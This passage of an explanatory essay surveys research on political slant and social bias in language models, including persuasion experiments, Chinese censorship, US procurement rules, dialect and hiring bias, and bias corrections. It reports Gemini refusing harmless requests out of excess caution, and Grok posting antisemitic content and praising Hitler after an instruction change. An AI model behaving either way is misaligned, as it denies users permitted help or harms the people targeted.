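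### When the language changes the answer

Amayuelas and colleagues also tested whether a neutral request produces texts with the same slant in different languages. For each model, language and topic, they collected ten texts arguing for, ten arguing against and ten written in response to a neutral request. They converted the texts into embeddings and trained a simple classifier to distinguish supporting texts from opposing ones. The classifier then gave each neutral text a position between −1 and +1. They call the average position the neutral point. Each model's own texts define both ends of its scale, so nobody has to decide where the centre is, but the result cannot show whether both ends are skewed.

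The neutral point varied about five times as much with language as with the choice of model. Most of this variation was specific to a topic, so no language was consistently further to one side. The eleven models also showed similar patterns. Switching from one company's assistant to another's would therefore shift the neutral point less, on average, than switching from English to Thai.

However, these comparisons leave out most of the variation. About 88% of it was among neutral texts that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, while differences between models accounted for only about 1.4%. Some of this variation is expected, because the ten requests differed in genre and subtopic as well as wording. But with so much variation, a single answer is poor evidence of a chatbot's politics.

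The language result is also limited because each phrase had only one translation, made by another AI model, so an odd word choice in Thai could look like an effect of the language itself. Swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language, so translation could explain a good part of the effect but probably not all of it.

### Where the lean comes from

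Pretraining text is the best-supported source of models' political stances, because Ceron and colleagues found that these stances closely matched those in the training texts. Post-training may then push models further left. Amayuelas and colleagues cite research by Faulborn and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left, though such measures were unstable across prompts.

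There is little direct evidence for the popular explanation that models' political slant comes from the raters, who are often young and might be more liberal than the public. The explanation is plausible, but the results of Elle and of Bhatia and colleagues, on reward models and preference data, do not fit it well.

Developers may also produce a political lean while trying to make models accurate. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on datasets to score true statements above false ones. These models tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was larger in larger models. Open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences had a similar lean.

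The reward models started from language models that already associated some political positions with the style of careful, factual writing, perhaps because of who writes such text. Training for truth could have strengthened that association even if the datasets were not partisan. If so, a developer could use neutral raters and still end up with a slanted model. The slant does not show that left-wing views are more accurate. Many political statements are about values, and no dataset of facts can show that taxes on the rich ought to rise.

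Some apparent slant may also be accuracy. A model that reports the scientific consensus on climate change will look left-leaning to many Americans. The Decoder makes this objection to the *Post*'s test, but it applies only to some topics. It does little to explain the death penalty results in *IssueBench*, where the models opposed a policy that even Democrats were split on.

### Experiments on changing users' opinions

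Several experiments show that a politically slanted model can change what people think. Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans either an unmodified version of ChatGPT, one with a liberal slant or one with a conservative slant. In one task, people formed views on little-known subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In another, they played a mayor dividing money among services such as education and policing. Members of both parties moved towards the slant of the version they had talked to. People who said they knew more about AI moved less.

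The topics were deliberately obscure so that participants would not arrive with firm opinions. People are probably harder to sway on abortion or gun control. But voters often face questions they know little about, such as a local budget or a technical ballot measure, and these are the questions they might ask an assistant about.

Writing assistants can affect users' opinions without any conversation. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing that it is, others had one that suggested the opposite, and a control group wrote without help. The posts leaned toward the position in the suggestions, which is unsurprising because people accepted some of the suggested text. The writers' own answers in a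 survey afterwards also shifted toward that position.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that it was biased or had influenced them. Reading similar arguments as a fixed text had less effect than receiving them as suggestions while writing, so the information alone does not explain the change. Perhaps people come to believe what they have just helped to write. Warning participants about the bias before or after the writing task did not remove the effect.

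This last result casts doubt on whether disclaimers work. It also makes the studies of perceived slant less reassuring, because readers comparing two answers side by side may notice a slant that people accepting suggestions as they write would miss.

It is not clear how long such changes in opinion last. Fisher's and Jakesch's teams measured opinions right after the task. A shift that faded by the next day could still matter to someone using an assistant on the way to vote, but it would be less worrying than one that lasted for months.

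In all these experiments, the researchers created the slant, so the results show what a biased assistant could do more than what today's assistants do by default. Fisher's experiment cannot measure the effect of ordinary ChatGPT, because ordinary ChatGPT was the baseline. If it had moved everyone slightly to the left, the shift would have occurred in all three groups, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

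*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) came closer to testing models' default behavior. In the study, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, none of which had been instructed to persuade anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That is a large change for a short conversation, but the study compared answers before and after, so some participants may have changed theirs because they guessed what it was about. The study also covered only older models, a single campaign and conversations that researchers had arranged.

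An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to use either an ordinary assistant or one that its developer had made more balanced, then asking about their views some weeks later. The developer could make the second version by using, for example, the neutral instructions that Westwood and colleagues tried.

### ChatGPT's memory before the 2026 midterms

Audits usually send questions to a model that has no information about the person asking, but many users have an assistant that draws on their earlier conversations. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races to see what difference this makes.

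Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension sent questions through each participant's own account. The questions included where the Ohio Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption and whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without being given the memory setting.

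Because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, asking twice with memory off let the researchers see how much the slant varied by chance and compare that with the difference between the two settings. Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This figure alone shows only that memory changed the slant, although CITP describes the change as more partisan slant.

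With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. It outright recommended how to vote in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone.

The effect is small, equivalent to the judges moving about one answer in ten by a single step. But the design supports a causal claim, because the same person's account received the same question under both settings. The comparison may understate the effect of personalisation, since ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even when memory is off. CITP calls the analysis preliminary and says the numbers may change.

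Timoneda's scripted users told the assistant their politics, but ChatGPT never received the Princeton participants' survey answers. It must have inferred enough about their politics from earlier conversations, perhaps from remarks about a job, a church or a news story, to give partisan answers without being asked for them.

If ChatGPT's default leans left, memory would reduce the lean for Republicans and increase it for Democrats. A Republican and a Democrat who asked the same question about a race would then read slightly different accounts, each a little closer to what the reader already believed. The audit measured the answers but not the participants' opinions afterwards, so it cannot show whether the differences changed anyone's mind.

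## Values set deliberately by owners and governments

Some of the leanings in a language model's answers are deliberate. A company's owner can have a line written into the system prompt or have a team collect training examples that all take one side, and a government can make certain answers a condition of doing business. Other leanings can arise without such a decision. For example, ChatGPT's memory could tilt its answers about a Senate race even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

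Such instructions work differently from preference data, in which each rater's choice is one among thousands. If a company added the line "Describe assisted dying as a form of killing" to its system prompt, every user who asked about assisted dying would get a different answer from the next message on, and the company could delete the line just as quickly. Fine-tuning on one-sided examples takes longer, but it changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies can carry out a legal duty through any of these methods or through a filter. The choice of method matters abroad because a system prompt or filter applies only to the company's own service, while anyone who downloads the model also gets the effects of its training.

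### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok as a chatbot that also replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, an xAI engineer instructed it to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change and said it would publish the system prompt.

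Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI explained the episode at the end of that week. Its statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot and called this "independent of the underlying language model". Another part of the statement, quoted by The Post Millennial, dates the update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and says that it brought back "deprecated instructions", meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use. The update was active for 16 hours, so until about 3 p.m. the next day. According to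 Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the old code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

If xAI's explanation is right, a change in instructions altered how Grok replied to everyone for most of a day, without any retraining. Czopek thinks training probably also contributed, and a model trained more firmly against praising Hitler might have ignored the same instructions. Outsiders cannot easily check xAI's explanation, and it does not settle whether the "politically incorrect" line made things worse.

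xAI asked for a less politically correct chatbot, but there is no sign that it wanted one that praised Hitler. An owner can choose a direction without controlling how far the model goes. The model may also go less far than the owner wants. The *Washington Post*'s audit found that Grok still gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers. Musk blamed the training text, complaining in a post quoted by Maginative that the internet holds far more left-wing than right-wing writing because the right "doesn't write very much."

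### What Chinese models leave out

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. Companies must register a service before launching it. By November 2025, they had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia.

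Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. These gaps shrank on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or customers cannot fully explain them. The law is a more likely cause, though to be safe, companies may also censor more than it requires.

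*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions. Some of the responses counted as refusals were replies that the model had no information about the person.

An inaccurate answer, unlike a refusal, does not show users that something is missing. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. NIST belongs to a rival government, and the ratio alone does not show how often DeepSeek's models repeated these narratives.

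Outside politics, the rules seem to have much less effect. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that eight Chinese models refused to answer financial questions in 18 of 23,736 attempts. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

### Whether the censorship travels

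The same financial test shows that a downloaded model can answer questions that its developer's own service refuses. Kimi K2.6 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. On the service run by its developer, Moonshot, it refused 20 questions, including six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. When another company, NanoGPT, hosted the model, it answered all 20, so the refusals probably came from a filter on Moonshot's service. DeepSeek's service seems to have a filter too. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sending it sensitive topics sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

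Other censorship is in a model's weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues in which DeepSeek's R1 censored political answers in several languages. Models distilled from R1 (trained on its output) inherited the behaviour.

How much censorship a copy retains depends on the developer and the language. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts used to study censorship in R1. That count would miss answers that repeat the official line, and prompts chosen with R1 in mind may exaggerate the contrast with R1. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was about as censored in Chinese as the most censored DeepSeek model it had tested. In English, Spanish and Arabic, the Moonshot model was relatively uncensored. A Chinese speaker in Madrid could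 therefore get a more censored answer than a neighbour who asked the same model in Spanish.

Developers abroad can also try to remove what remains. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that edited R1's weights so that it answered sensitive questions while largely keeping its performance on benchmarks. Albergotti reports that a DeepSeek model denied the Uyghur camps, but a model distilled from it acknowledged them. In tests for *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), however, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant. Perhaps refusals are easier to remove than a slanted selection of facts, because a developer can see a refusal at once. Most people who use a downloaded model will not edit its weights.

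### Inferring intent from answers

In China, researchers can compare a model's answers with a published legal requirement, but elsewhere they often have only the answers. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported.

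The researchers used two steps to avoid asking the model for an opinion directly. First, the model answered a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." The same model then read that description in a new conversation and judged what its writer probably thought of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers had labelled each person with political tags, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the scores for each of 61 tags.

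American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive values, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority.

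This evidence does not fully support the study's title. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the ratings rather than the descriptions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also resembled xAI's, which is hard to explain by their owners' politics.

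Training text is another possible explanation. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state-controlled media in the training data. The evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models (Fortune, 2026). If the explanation is right, a government can influence a foreign model without instructing its developer, even if the developer does not share the government's views.

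### American rules on "woke AI"

The US federal government has used its power as a customer to influence the values of language models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 23, 2025, covers models that federal agencies buy. It was partly a response to an AI model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, in its images.

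The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specification or evaluations. If an agency ends a contract for noncompliance, the vendor pays to remove the model.

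The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also request system prompts, details of filters, results from paired political prompts, and a list of changes made to satisfy another government. The office's guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

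Agencies have applied this differently. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) made a clause on the two principles mandatory in the department's contracts for language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, went through three versions of its clause. The table draws on GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for the March draft, and on accounts of the later versions in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

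| GSA version | What the contractor must do | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to keep the model truthful and free of dogmas such as DEI | Test the model with benchmarks it need not disclose, and suspend use until problems are fixed |
| June draft | Ensure truthfulness and neutrality, with DEI no longer named | Charge removal costs only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem |
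| October final | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately | Test for "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend use at any time |

The March draft also left out the order's exception for judgements that users request or can see. It would have barred models from refusing government requests on the basis of a company's own policies, replacing the developer's value choices with the government's.

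The October version dropped most of the language on neutrality, but other agencies kept it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in an October 20 memo, the Pentagon called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied contract templates for enforcing them. A company selling the same model to both agencies could therefore face different requirements from each.

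It is unclear whether any of this has changed what the public reads. A vendor could write a special system prompt for federal customers and leave its ordinary assistant unchanged, or it could decide that maintaining one model for everyone is cheaper.

### The dispute over neutrality

The best argument for a neutrality rule is that someone who gets a letter from a benefits office cannot choose a different government, and her taxes paid for the assistant that drafted it. People expect civil servants to be even-handed even though nobody can define impartiality exactly. A rough standard still rules out a lot, and paired requests can reveal unequal treatment without anyone having to decide where the political centre is. Hidden slant is a particular concern because most writers in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not notice that their assistant was biased. The order also permits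 opinions that users ask for and allows companies to sell other models to other customers.

Critics reply that someone still has to decide what counts as neutral. Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is a cultural and ideological idea, which makes rules enforcing it easy to abuse. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who prefers open competition between viewpoints to a supposedly neutral viewpoint.

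The order's wording supports their argument. Its definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, but also incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asks a model why banks reject mortgage applications from some racial groups more often, truth-seeking may require the model to mention evidence of discrimination, but the same sentence could count as dogma under the neutrality principle. Officials would have to decide whether it does, and a later administration could use equally vague wording against different ideas.

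EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations made a similar objection to the June draft, warning that undefined standards, combined with the government's own tests, could push developers to adapt their models to an administration's politics. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports a more practical complaint from contractors, with a trade coalition saying that companies supplying other developers' models generally cannot guarantee neutrality.

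These objections are weaker against a duty to treat opposing requests alike than against a list of suspect ideas. GSA's final clause no longer contains such a list, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Companies that want federal contracts therefore have a reason to guess what officials will dislike. This pressure is much weaker than in China, where a company must register before it can offer a service to the public.

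### How much disclosure would settle

Buyl and colleagues would rather have governments require transparency than neutrality, and the American order accepts disclosure as a way to comply. Publishing system prompts and filter rules would help show who chose a slant. A list of changes made for foreign governments could reveal a filter like Moonshot's before a customer encountered it.

But a published prompt is useful only if it is complete. Before July 2025, xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompt, but it said the harmful instructions came in through a separate piece of code. A prompt also does not show what training put into the weights. *Six misconceptions* notes that outsiders cannot separate the effects of weights and filters in closed models. In the American system, the documents go to the agency buying the model, which need not publish them. Hickok (2026) also criticises the December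 guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

Even complete disclosure would not settle the argument about neutrality. Two people could read an instruction to present both sides of the assisted dying debate, agree that the assistant follows it, and still disagree about whether presenting both sides is fair.

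## Bias correction and decisions about people

Equal treatment is easier to define for people than for political views. If two job applications differ only in the applicant's name, they should get the same decision. Software already helps employers decide whom to interview. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

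### What training against bias rewards

If an answer describes a group as lazy, raters can mark it down, and preference training then teaches the model to avoid such statements. But suppose a model recommends Emily for an executive job and, in another conversation, recommends Lakisha for a secretarial one. Both answers are polite and could be reasonable on their own. Bias in such recommendations is visible only when someone compares many answers, which raters don't normally do.

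This kind of training therefore mostly rewards inoffensive wording. It can leave in place associations the model learned from pretraining text, and these may still affect its choices when nobody mentions race or sex.

The training does have some effect. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models praised the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did. This test also measures what models write, which raters can see and correct.

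### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known evidence of covert bias in language models comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The study paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a version in standard American English. For example, one tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and the standard version began "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each version into the prompt "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", which did not mention race, and compared the probabilities that models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

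The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly favoured positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but the adjectives they most strongly associated with speakers of African American English were all negative. Across the models, these hidden associations were more negative than any that researchers had recorded among Americans in a series of studies going back to 1933.

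Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They tended to match speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over a life sentence for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

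These percentages are not estimates of harm in real trials, because no court would decide a case on one tweet. They also combine results from several models, most of them much weaker than GPT-4. But the bias does not seem to be against non-standard English in general. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and found that a general bias of this kind did not adequately explain the results.

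To see what feedback training changed, they compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct mention of African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| A text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the improvement in open attitudes was statistically significant, and it widened the gap between open and hidden attitudes. Hofmann and colleagues write that models with feedback training show stronger hidden prejudice, but there was no significant increase in this comparison. The two models may differ in other ways, so feedback training may not explain the whole change.

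Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to a lack of examples in common feedback datasets that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often preferred other texts to those in African American English and were about 4% less accurate on the dialect. If so, preference training could also teach a model to disfavour the dialect, even if no rater intended it.

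*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3. The models rated the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as politeness and laziness. When they rated each tweet separately, they rated the standard English version more favourably on nearly every trait, though most of the gaps were small or moderate. When they rated both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

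The side-by-side test resembles hiring in one respect, since employers also compare applicants. But it probably exaggerates the effect, because the two tweets differ only in dialect, while real applicants differ in many ways.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give each African American English tweet the scores it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, this training narrowed the gap on half of the traits but widened it on others, including intelligence. Results were just as mixed when it rated tweets side by side. Training aimed directly at this bias did not reliably remove it, at least in a small model.

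### Associations in a model that passes bias tests

Hidden associations extend beyond dialect. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, which it passed. For example, when a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" over a stereotyped answer 98% of the time.

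They then adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words. Models have no comparable reaction times, so the researchers simply asked them to assign each word in a list to one of two groups. For sex and school subjects, the score is

bias = share of the girl's words that are humanities + share of the boy's words that are sciences − 1

In one reply, GPT-4 assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and the reverse to "boy". The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete split. GPT-4 also assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", for a score of 1.

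Some of that last result may come from associations with the colour, since black means bad in many English phrases. When Bai and colleagues used names of African origin instead, the bias was weaker but still present. They found stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 topics across eight models, all trained with feedback.

To test whether such associations affect decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job. The effects on decisions were generally weaker than the word associations. The task forces a model to treat the candidates differently, whereas a real adviser could recommend both for the executive job.

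Bai's team, whose paper later appeared in *PNAS*, found that bias remained after alignment. They did not test base models, so their results can't show how much bias alignment had removed.

### Gemini's historical images

A correction can also go too far. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want images of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as particular historical settings.

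According to the same account, the model also grew more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and promised better testing before future launches.

Google did not say exactly how it had tuned the feature, which ran on a separate image model, Imagen 2, but the problem it described could also affect text. A request for "a doctor" leaves the doctor's race and sex open, so the developer has to choose whether the results should reflect the world's population, one country's doctors or something else. A request for an eighteenth-century European court leaves much less open, so a rule that suits the first request will produce errors in the second unless the model can tell them apart.

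### Hiring decisions that favour the other side

Recent hiring audits suggest that something similar has happened with names. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models a job posting and a candidate's profile, and asked whether to interview the candidate, "yes" or "no". The profiles came in pairs that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. GPT-3.5 reached different decisions in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose to interview only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap in interview rates of 2.12 percentage points. A large field experiment with human recruiters found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, also in favour of White names.

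None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results were weak, and the other four showed no clear gap. The table gives results for four models in percentage points, including those from a similar test of men's and women's names.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.12, favouring White names | 1.92, favouring men |
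| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | No clear gap | 5.80, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 1.04, favouring Black names | 2.12, favouring women |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first reversed the bias in pretraining text and later came closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they tested no base models, and their evidence for the earlier bias comes only from GPT-3.5. GPT-5.4 mini's result shows that a current model can treat the names almost equally in a simple test.

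However, a simple test may miss much of a model's bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with short prompts that warned models against discrimination, and found almost no bias. They then kept the warnings and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash began to favour Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when the prompts included details from Meta. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Across the tests, realistic details produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

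Meta's description included phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", which might have led the models to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks removed this language, and the gaps stayed about the same. The racial gap disappeared when the three commercial models were asked to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no racial gap, and then introduce one by adding a sentence about high standards.

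Reading the models' explanations would not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Removing names may not be enough, because the open models also favoured candidates who listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those who listed one from Georgetown or Emory.

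These results seem to conflict with those of Hofmann's and Bai's teams, but the tests differ. Names are an obvious sign of race, so developers probably considered them when training models against bias, while dialect is easier to overlook. A model might therefore favor an applicant because of her name but penalize her for the way she writes. Bai and colleagues also made models choose between two candidates, whereas Gao and colleagues had them judge one at a time.

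The direction of bias can also vary with the country and the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women, but suggests the result may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job descriptions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes mixed results for India. Models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often in one study, but changing the names in interview transcripts had no significant effect in another. The paper also cites an audit in which the order of the candidates mattered about as much as their demographics. A gap of one or two points from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a particular product.

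### Removing race and gender from the calculation

Because warnings in the prompt were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent text. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference between the two averages to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They did the same for gender.

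They then calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along that direction. During use, they moved every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u is the activation's position along u. If the averages were 2 for one group and 6 for the other, b would be 4. If one CV produced a position of 5.5 and another produced 2.5, the correction would move both to 4. The parts of the activation at right angles to u stay the same, so in principle the model can still use information about skills and experience.

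In four open models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked for the college groups, which suggests that the models had inferred race from them and were not just responding to the colleges' prestige. The correction lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

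This is a promising correction for hiring software, but an employer that can only use a closed model through its developer's service cannot apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested only for bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women, mostly without detailed job descriptions. The edit could also do harm in other uses, such as helping someone describe racial discrimination, where the model needs the information about race that the edit suppresses.

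### Answers that change with the user's name

Most people are more likely to ask a chatbot to help with their own CV than to judge someone else's. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, by OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), defines first-person fairness as fairness to the person using the chatbot. Unlike the studies in which models refused users because of an identity they had stated, this one changed only the user's first name, which ChatGPT may have stored from an earlier conversation.

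Researchers took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies for users with different names. GPT-4o then compared the replies. If the reply to Mary suggested nursing and the reply to John suggested medicine, GPT-4o could count the pair as a harmful stereotype. Since ChatGPT's replies vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the number of pairs that showed the reverse pattern from this count.

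The resulting rate for gender was below 0.1% on a random sample of conversations for all the models tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 wrote stories. The later models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. For GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from instructions the user had written.

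Eloundou and colleagues compared four models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the finished versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. They used 18 tasks that had shown bias, plus the random sample. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the finished models. One user had typed "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's response to "Melissa" described a ratio of adults to infants, while its response to "Anthony" described chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model's response to both was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

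This is some of the clearest evidence that a stage of alignment can reduce bias, even when the only sign of gender is a name. It doesn't contradict Hofmann and colleagues, because raters can see a stereotype in a reply and mark it down. Part of the improvement may come from better accuracy or less varied replies, since a model that gives everyone the same answer has less room for stereotypes. OpenAI may also have made other corrections after SFT.

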